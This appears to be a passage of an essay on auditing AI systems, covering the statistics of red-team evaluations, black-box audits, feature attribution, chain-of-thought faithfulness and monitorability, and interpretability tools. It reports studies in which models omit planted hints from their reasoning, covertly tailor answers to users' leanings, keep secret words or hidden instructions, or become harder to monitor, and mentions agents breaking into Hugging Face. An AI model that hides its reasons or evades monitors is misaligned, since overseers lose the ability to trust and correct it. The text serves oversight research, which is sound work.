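A small trial can miss a high error rate. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes how a lawyer might try an AI tool on a handful of documents, find the results acceptable and rely on it from then on. But if the tool makes no errors on ten documents, its error rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

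A clean test result can be good evidence about common failures, but it provides almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful material. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through all 520 without a failure about 0.5% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would do so about 7% of the time. The clean result is 14 times as likely for the safer model, which is good evidence for the lower failure rate. If the rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the clean result is only 1.3 times as likely for the safer model.

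All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. If 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 scenarios, and the system handles every version of a scenario the same way, the tester has effectively run 30 tests and can only rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 10. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at how developers report results at or near zero. One of OpenAI's figures came from repeated runs of a single task, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count fits the formula. A "0%" reported without the underlying counts is even harder to use, because it could be 1 failure in 300, rounded down.

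The tests must also have the same mix of situations as real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test mostly on clear roads and then sell to someone who lives where it snows. If a fraction ε of test drives involve snow, a tester needs about 1/ε drives on average to see snow once, and about ln(20)/ε for a 95% chance of seeing it. With snow in 1 of every 10,000 test drives, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 drives. A tester who stops at 3,000 has a 74% chance of never seeing snow, and could then honestly report a low failure rate to a customer who will drive in snow on almost every trip.

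Black-box access isn't the obstacle here, because a tester who thinks of snow can go and find some. The trouble is the condition nobody thinks of. (A model that can tell when it is being tested breaks the assumption in a different way, which a later section takes up.)

A few well-chosen tests can provide more evidence than a large number of random ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers for an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A safe model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to resist a single attempt. If the unsafe model failed on 1 in 1,000 random prompts and the safe one on 1 in 2,000, equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. An attack that succeeds equally often on both kinds of model can't distinguish them, even if its success rate is high. Chosen tests also don't measure how often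 a model will fail in ordinary use, so an auditor can't infer that rate from the model's resistance to a good attack.

Testers can also get more out of each prompt by measuring how likely the model was to fail. A language model that refuses a dangerous request a hundred times may still have a small probability of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that probability for every test prompt, take the ten highest, and extrapolate to the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are rough, but simply counting failures would often have given zero. The method again assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same source. Most of the experiments also needed grey-box access because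 they used the model's output probabilities.

O'Neil's approach therefore works for harms that are common enough to show up in the records. If a hiring tool disadvantages women, a gap of several percentage points will usually be visible after a few thousand decisions. A catastrophic failure that happens once in a million cases may not appear in the records until after it has done serious harm.

### Whether something is wrong, and where

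O'Neil wants auditors to establish that a system does harm and engineers to find out why. This division of work suits a lender whose system makes one decision in one setting. An unjustified gap in approvals is a problem whichever part of the system produces it. Also, an auditor who was paid for repairs as well might look mainly for faults that are easy to repair.

Black-box testing suits language models less well, because developers sell the same model inside many products. Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 20% of those. Testing the two together would show 2% getting through. If the developer later offers the model without the filter, 10% will get through, which the combined test would not have revealed.

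Testing only the parts would be a mistake too, so somebody still has to test the whole system, as O'Neil would. Multiplying 10% by 20% gives the correct combined rate, 2%, only if the model and the filter fail independently, and *R-BED* advises against assuming this without evidence. The combined rate could be anything from zero to 10%, depending on how many of the requests that the model should have refused the filter catches.

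Casper and colleagues are right that black-box results offer limited help in repairing a model, but they are perhaps too pessimistic about such results in general. In the experiment with Gemma, an agent used only inputs and outputs to find that renaming two parameters made the error almost vanish. This gave programmers a workaround, but it didn't show the developer what to change in the model. With black-box results, the developer's main remedy is further training on the examples that went wrong, which Casper and colleagues warn can leave the underlying fault in place. Someone with the training data might trace the fault to its source, such as the ten years of résumés used to train Amazon's hiring tool.

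### The same answers from different rules

Very different rules can pass the same tests. This is a problem for O'Neil's most contentious reply, that an auditor needn't care about a system's reasoning as long as it keeps passing. On the 20 training photographs in the husky experiment, a rule that recognizes wolves and a rule that recognizes snow give identical answers, so studying those answers can't show which rule the classifier had learned.

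This is called underdetermination. Suppose a lender's model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applicants. A tester who tries 3,000 different ones leaves 1,045,576 untried, and a rule could approve or refuse each of those. So 2 to the power of 1,045,576 different rules fit the test results. Most of them are absurd, and it is reasonable to prefer simple ones, but more than one simple rule can fit. If everyone with a low income in the test data lives on the east side of town, and nobody else in the data does, the tester can't tell from the results whether the model refuses people with low incomes or people from the east side.

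A tester who can choose inputs can try cases that the records don't contain. For example, they can submit a high-income applicant from the east side, or show the classifier a husky on snow. Each test distinguishes between two rules that the tester has thought of.

Without that freedom, auditors sometimes build an imitation of the system. The news organisation The Markup had no access to the system that ranks products in Amazon's search results, so it collected listings from the site, trained a model to predict the rankings, and studied that model. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated the audit with five imitations, including one with The Markup's settings. All five were about equally accurate on new data (69% to 72%).

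When Rawal and colleagues applied SHAP to The Markup's imitation, the most important input was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews. The importances were different for a second imitation of the same type, which was trained with a software package's default settings and was equally accurate, at 69%. Amazon could therefore object that the findings of such an audit apply only to the imitation, not to Amazon's own system.

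That objection would be fair, though the experiment is not a pure case of underdetermination, because equally accurate models can still give different answers. Two models that are each wrong 31% of the time could in principle disagree on as many as 62% of cases. Each imitation was also wrong about Amazon itself in close to a third of cases, which is reason enough for caution.

Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs no imitation of the system. It measures how much knowing one fact about a product improves a prediction of what Amazon's system did with it. Like the imitations, this method ranked being an Amazon brand as the most important factor, but it also found one they had missed, whether Amazon was the seller. However, a fact can help predict a decision without influencing it. The method can even rate facts as important when the system never received them, which Rawal and colleagues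 consider an advantage. Their result is a good reason to investigate whether Amazon favours products it sells, but it doesn't establish that the ranking system uses the seller's identity.

The problem can also arise without imitation. *Signal or noise?* trained neural networks on the same data to classify heart traces, changing only the random numbers that start the training. All the networks performed well, but their attributions agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.52.

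*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking method can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models, unless it declines to rank the two. For example, if income and house price carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on income and another on house price. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and house price first for the other, while a stable ranking must put them in the same order for both. The proof is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The result matters most to someone who wants to know what drives loan decisions in general. Someone auditing one lender can give up stability, because they need an answer that is faithful to that lender's model.

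How much underdetermination weakens O'Neil's reply depends on what happens next and on what the law forbids. If two rules give the same decision for everyone a lender judges, the choice between them harms nobody. But once a new employer raises incomes on the east side, the rules give different decisions. O'Neil's answer, in a comment under her post, is constant monitoring, because things change in unexpected ways even in systems that people think they understand. Monitoring is reasonable for loans, since an auditor can notice a drift in approvals and the lender can reconsider the cases, but it is a poor answer for a system whose first failure would be a disaster.

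The law may also forbid a reason, not just an outcome. A scorecard could deduct points from men in a town where men's higher earnings make up for the deduction. Approval rates would be equal, so the scorecard would pass a test that compares them. The Finnish tribunal would still have rejected it, because the tribunal ruled out any use of gender. A paired test that changes only gender and compares the scores would catch the deduction without looking inside the scorecard. O'Neil's battery of tests should include a paired test.

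### Explanations built from outside

A mathematical result seems to support O'Neil's claim that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model.

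The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. First, the credits for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output for the baseline group. Second, if a model is a sum of simpler models, its credits are the sums of the simpler models' credits.

A model with only one input shows why this causes trouble, because the adding-up property then completely determines that input's credit. In this example, an applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline group has four people, one at each income in the table.

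| Income | Approval probability, model A | Approval probability, model B |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| £20,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| £40,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Credit for the applicant's income | 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 | 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 |

Under model A, earning £10,000 more would raise the applicant's probability to 0.7. Under model B, which might belong to a scheme for people on low incomes, it would cut the probability to 0.1. Income's credit is +0.1 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether a higher income would help. A tester who reads it as "more income is better" would be wrong about model B.

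Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with many inputs and with any rule the tester uses to interpret the credits. This affects practical questions, such as what an applicant should change to get a loan or whether a model relies on an irrelevant input.

The proof applies only to types of model flexible enough that their behaviour near one case doesn't determine their behaviour elsewhere, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply to a linear scorecard, where the credit for income is income's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average, so a tester who knows that difference can recover the coefficient exactly. The main theorem is also a worst-case result, which shows that SHAP can give misleading credits but not that it does so for every network.

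The theorem applies equally to Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the model's internals, so it is not a result against black-box access specifically. In the example, anyone who can run the model can settle the question by entering £40,000 and reading the result. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that once a tester has a definite question, simply running the model many times can work better than a sophisticated attribution method.

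People can also misread a correct attribution. Suppose a model estimates body weight by subtracting the weight of a person's shoes from the reading on a set of scales. The model is right to do this even if shoe weight has no connection with body weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to inputs like shoe weight. This describes the model accurately, but it misleads a reader who concludes that people with heavy shoes weigh less. Casper and colleagues note that a company under audit can also deliberately make black-box explanations misleading.

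O'Neil has good reason to distrust a list of important factors, and an auditor can find out whether a lender harms a group without one. But a refused applicant needs an explanation of her own case, because learning that the lender treats women and men equally on average doesn't tell her why it turned her down or whether it had her income right. A statement such as "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" is also an explanation, and the lender, or anyone else who can run the model, can check whether it is true.

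## Can a model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

A language model that screens loan applications will usually give a sensible reason for rejecting one, whether or not that reason affected the decision.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, so a chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it. An explanation that the model writes after its decision, like the apology at PocketOS, can't have affected that decision. The model may just be reading the conversation and suggesting a plausible reason, as an outsider could. (Even for simple addition, a model's stated method can differ from its internal one, as the next section describes.) *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such explanations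 reflect genuine introspection, and points out that they can change between runs on the same input.

People often can't read the raw chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that a developer may release only a summary, which can leave out hesitations and changes of mind or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

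### Faithful, or useful to a monitor?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what caused the decision. A chain of thought is monitorable if a person or a second model can use it to detect a behaviour such as cheating more accurately than a simple baseline would. An unfaithful chain of thought can still be monitorable. For example, it might give a false reason for cheating but still reveal that the model cheated.

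A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues asked models whether pieces of code had security flaws, then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grades for one model, DeepSeek-14B, matched the human grades 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have matched 53%. Of 34 incorrect analyses from three models, the jury marked only 4 as incorrect. In one of the incorrect analyses, the model described a memory fault that couldn't happen in that code, and all three judges accepted it. It was possible to do better with the same material, since a human expert who worked from it agreed much more closely with the original human grades.

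### The planted-hint experiment

Testers can check for omissions by planting a cause and seeing whether it turns up in the reasoning:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. See whether the answer changes to C.
4. If it does, check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

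The first three steps are a counterfactual test. If the answer changes, the tester has good evidence that the hint changed it, though answers can also change by chance. The result is the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If 40 of 100 answers change, and 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the professor, the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there is no evidence that the hint affected them.

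Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their hints included an answer suggested by a supposed expert and patterns in where the correct answers to example questions appeared. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that these hints systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought.

Researchers at Anthropic then tested two models built to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, the hint appeared in the chain of thought 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, in a setting where it led the model to exploit hints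 more often. Those hints appeared in the model's chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

Young gave 12 open models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer least often, at 35.5%. These figures depend on the marking method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 responses, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points, so the results alone don't show that models have improved since 2025.

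An agent may come across a hint in an email or a document instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* on 15 open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw emails and browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool.

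Gema and colleagues then counted how often, among answers that matched the user's leanings, the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. On every model, this happened less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the user's preference. The difference between evidence in a message and evidence from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. They also measured the share of all responses that followed the user's leanings without stating a decision to do so. On every model, this share was higher when the evidence came through a tool, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points.

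Omission may not explain the whole gap of 8 to 77 points. Only about half of the answers matched the user's leanings, and some of those may have matched by coincidence, in which case there was no tailoring to report. If evidence from tools influences models less, coincidences would account for a larger share of the matches when the evidence comes from tools. These results should still worry auditors who rely on chains of thought to find out what swayed an agent, because agents get much of their information through tools.

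Reading only the final answer is worse. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a search for words related to the hint covered 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The keyword search was crude and may overstate how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear in a long chain of thought for other reasons. But 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought contained at least one of the words, while none of its 819 answers did.

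Models also give unfaithful reasons when the prompt contains no planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both and argued coherently for each answer.

### How much does an omission matter?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any chain of thought leaves things out, because a few paragraphs can't contain everything in the computation. For some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that the hint experiment had flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures.

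Omitting a reason is different from giving a false one, but the difference can be small for someone contesting a decision. If a model's reasoning lists an applicant's income and debts but leaves out the native language that tipped the decision, the applicant doesn't learn about the one factor worth contesting.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended chains of thought in 2025 on different grounds. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without working anything out, so its reasoning need not mention the hint. METR's researchers therefore used clues too complicated for the models to exploit without written working. In 21,272 such runs, they found only three in which a model plausibly left out both its reasoning steps and its use of the clue.

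This strongly supports monitoring chains of thought for complicated misconduct, such as a plan to sabotage a project. It is much less reassuring about discrimination, because a name or a neighbourhood can sway a loan decision without any step-by-step reasoning. The argument also weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought.

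A developer can also measure how well monitors perform without settling whether a model's reasoning is faithful. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) took this approach and found that how well models could be monitored varied considerably between model families. OpenAI now compares monitors that see only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or both. If the reasoning helps a monitor catch more misconduct, it is worth reading even if it is incomplete. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time.

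### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can also describe deliberation that does not affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points in their reasoning. They had a second model predict the answer from the text so far, cut off the reasoning and made the original model answer at once, and used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations.

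On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning, long before the second model could predict the answer from the text. On harder graduate-level science questions, all three methods got better at predicting DeepSeek-R1's answer at about the same pace, which suggests that the model needed its written reasoning. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, where the gap between the probe and the second model shrank by only about half on the harder questions.

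Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative". That may be too strong, since a model could settle on an answer early and still use the remaining text to check it. But stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions, with similar accuracy. Similarly, a model that refuses a routine loan might not need its long discussion of pros and cons to reach that decision.

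The hint experiment isn't designed to find every kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman match three kinds with tests:

| What may be wrong | Test |
|---|---|
| The reasoning justifies an answer the model had already reached | Plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words don't describe its computation | Cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse as expected |
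| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the answers get worse |

### Testing the tests

To check whether such tests work, researchers need chains of thought already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken. They labelled 3,066 chains of thought from ten models this way and ran the leading faithfulness metrics on them.

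Most metrics did little better than guessing. The best score on whole chains was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, so that metric would rank a faithful chain above an unfaithful one 70% of the time. The best score on single steps was 0.59. Neither of the two best metrics carried over to the other setting, and both took a lot of compute to run.

These results undermine many published faithfulness scores, including some that Zaman and Srivastava might cite to defend a model. But part of the benchmark depends on the definition of unfaithfulness they dispute. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a group of tasks with misleading hints, in which a chain that follows a hint counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint or attributes the answer to a made-up source. By that standard, 87.5% of the 1,016 chains in this group were unfaithful. Someone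 who regards omissions as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness would reject some of those labels.

### Do explanations help predict behaviour?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation by what someone can do with it. They gave a second model a patient's details and the first model's diagnosis, and asked it to predict the first model's diagnosis for a patient who differed in one or two facts. Then they repeated the test with the first model's explanation included. Their score is

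(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge that outsiders lack.

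The average does not show how badly some explanations failed. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve despite that principle, again killing the men.

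Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models' misleading explanations generally cover for bias. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education raised the risk by about 40%. The models seem to have had more trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts than the most sensitive ones.

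### Training models to report their reasons

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train a model to stop omitting such influences from its reasoning. They ran the model on questions with and without a planted hint, then had a second model read the reasoning from the hinted version and predict the first model's answer to the version without the hint. They rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the prediction was wrong, they had the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence, then trained it on the rewritten version. Reasoning that attributed the answer to a hint with no effect also counted as a failure, so the model couldn't succeed by mentioning every hint.

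The training raised the monitor's score by 35 points on questions with planted hints. Prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points for more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The comparison isn't exact, because the score for hints combines the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears, while the other figure is plain accuracy. But the training also failed to carry over to hints against an answer instead of for it. The model seems to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, and much less about reporting influences in general.

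Karvonen and colleagues used the more varied experiments from CHIVE, their prompt-editing pipeline. They showed a model one of its own conversations with a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the edit would change its behaviour. CHIVE had already run the edits, so the researchers could train the model on the correct answers. Two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, improved substantially, even on planted hints and on conversations from a different source, neither of which the training had included.

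This improvement doesn't require self-knowledge. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each learned to predict the other as accurately as the other learned to predict itself. This result seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' conclusion about self-knowledge, although the two experiments used different models and asked them for different things.

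Karvonen and colleagues had less success with explanations in the model's own words, the kind users want. After training, Qwen3.5-397B correctly attributed its answers to planted hints 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On other conversations, the explanations produced after training helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

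### Can an unfaithful reason still be evidence?

When a tribunal asks a caseworker why she refused a benefit, she can't supply a trace of her brain activity, so the tribunal judges the reasons she gives. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Follow the Norm*, drawing on Bovens's account of accountability. They argue that a forum, such as a tribunal, judges the explanation an actor offers, so a model's stated rationale is useful evidence even if the model made it up afterwards. They treat the model as a stand-in for an actor during an audit, but don't claim that it bears responsibility.

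Nguyen and colleagues trained three small models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, or on inverted versions of those rules, and gave them moral dilemmas. The original models justified their choices by appealing to safety, while those trained on inverted rules gave self-interested reasons. An auditor could therefore look for the influence of training data in the reasons a model gives. But instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a company places before a conversation, could suppress these reasons or bring them out, so a company could make its system give more respectable reasons without retraining it.

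A forum that relies on the stated reason may also judge the wrong reason. Anyone who read only GPT-5.2's first answer would debate whether refusing to act is a sound principle, and might never ask about gender. If the Finnish lender had used a language model that gave low income as its reason for refusals, the applicant might have sent in his payslips, and the tribunal might never have considered gender and language.

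The comparison with officials also leaves out why their reasons carry weight. Colleagues can hold a caseworker to her reason in the next case, and she can lose her job if she lied. A model faces no such consequences, so the company that uses it has to be held to the model's stated reasons. Nguyen and colleagues are right that a rationale belongs in the evidence, but a forum should treat it as a claim to test, which took one more prompt in the case of GPT-5.2's principle.

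### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning as well as watching its actions. They only partly reported whether the reasoning is readable and faithful, how much misconduct monitors miss, and what access outsiders get to raw chains of thought and to details of the model's design.

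Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish full sets of faithfulness tests. Anthropic publishes scores from an automated audit, which show that unfaithful thinking persists but becomes less common in more powerful models. OpenAI also publishes some faithfulness results, while Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically. The companies use different definitions and mostly private tests, so outsiders can't compare the figures or easily reproduce them. Developers have let METR read raw chains of thought under agreed terms, but they have reason to limit access because competitors could use the text to train their own models.

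Some of the disclosures are unfavourable to the companies that made them. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessors and better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to keep reasoning monitorable.

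## What does examining a model's internals add?

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method. One group of internal steps estimated that the total was around 92, another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it had to end in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

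During training, the model learned to add and separately learned to write explanations like the ones people write. Nothing forced its explanation to match the method it used. The method it used and the one it described both give 95, so the answer alone couldn't have shown that they differed.

Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour from its activations and weights. Some only read the activations, while others change them and observe the effect on the output. The difference matters because a model can contain information that plays no part in its decision.

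### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

Boppana and colleagues used a probe to predict a model's answer while it was still reasoning. The simplest kind is a linear probe. To build one for native language, a tester runs a lender's model on many applications, records the activations at one layer, and labels each set with the applicant's native language. The tester then fits a logistic regression, as for the Allegheny tool, but uses activations instead of facts about a family. The probe returns the probability that the applicant's native language is, for example, Swedish. If it predicts well on new applications, the activations contain information about the applicant's native language that a weighted sum can extract.

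That doesn't make the lender guilty of anything. Suppose its network computes two numbers before the last step. The number a is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the applicant speaks Swedish and 0 otherwise. The last step is

score = 0.3 + 0.5a + 0c

A probe could read the language from c with perfect accuracy, but the network multiplies c by zero, so it never affects a decision.

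Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular activation to produce its output. The tester runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Suppose Anna has a high income and speaks Swedish, so she scores 0.8, while Mikko has neither advantage and scores 0.3. Copying Anna's activation c into Mikko's run leaves his score at 0.3, but copying her activation a raises it to 0.8. The model therefore uses a and ignores c, at least for these two applicants.

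A change in the output is good evidence that the copied activation matters, but the lack of a change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because networks can hold the same information in several places. If this network stored income twice and used the larger number, setting either one to zero would leave Anna's score at 0.8, and only setting both to zero would lower it. The same problem arose with the Finnish applicant, whose gender and language seemed harmless when the tester changed them one at a time.

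Steering changes activations without copying them from another run. The tester adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

One way to get the direction v is to take the model's activations for an honest answer and subtract those for a dishonest one. Steering adds v to the activations while the model writes a new response. If the response changes in the expected way, v can affect the behaviour, but it may have nothing to do with how the model normally produces that behaviour.

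### Features and the paths between them

A probe finds only what the tester thought to look for, and single units are hard to interpret. Many of them respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It takes in an activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

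h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is in this case, and b is a constant. In a common version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where ĥ is the sum above and no f can be negative. The first part penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so most of the f's end up at zero. The activation at the word "Dallas" might come out as a strong Texas feature, a weaker feature for cities, and nothing from thousands of others.

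A person or another model labels each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training rewards only reconstruction, whether or not anyone can understand the features, and that a label may describe something that tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labelled "fraud" might respond to any discussion of banks. A list of active features therefore shows what the model may be representing, but not which features affected the output.

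Attribution graphs are meant to supply the missing connections. Each graph is a diagram showing which features contributed to which others as the model produced one output from one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues made one for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In that graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

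The graph shows how a substitute model reaches its answer. Lindsey and colleagues had trained this more readable model, with 30 million features, to imitate parts of Claude, so they had to check the finding on Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features in Claude, activated features for California instead, and got "Sacramento". If Claude had simply memorized the sentence about Dallas, there would be no reason to expect this.

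Attribution graphs can also expose false reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the graph shows that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. A simpler test supported the same conclusion, because Claude's reasoning arrived at whatever answer the researchers suggested. The graph also shows how the suggestion entered the reasoning, which the planted-hint experiment doesn't.

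Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of a prompt and not another, so in the cosine example it doesn't show why Claude used the suggested answer at all.

### Descriptions in words

Reading graphs and lists of features takes time and practice, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in plain English. An activation oracle takes some of a model's activations and a question about them, and returns an answer. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about a model's instructions and requests to use the activations from a passage to predict the words before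 or after it.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle found the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier internal tool found it just 4% of the time. On models that followed hidden instructions without revealing them, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52%. The oracles needed only one question each.

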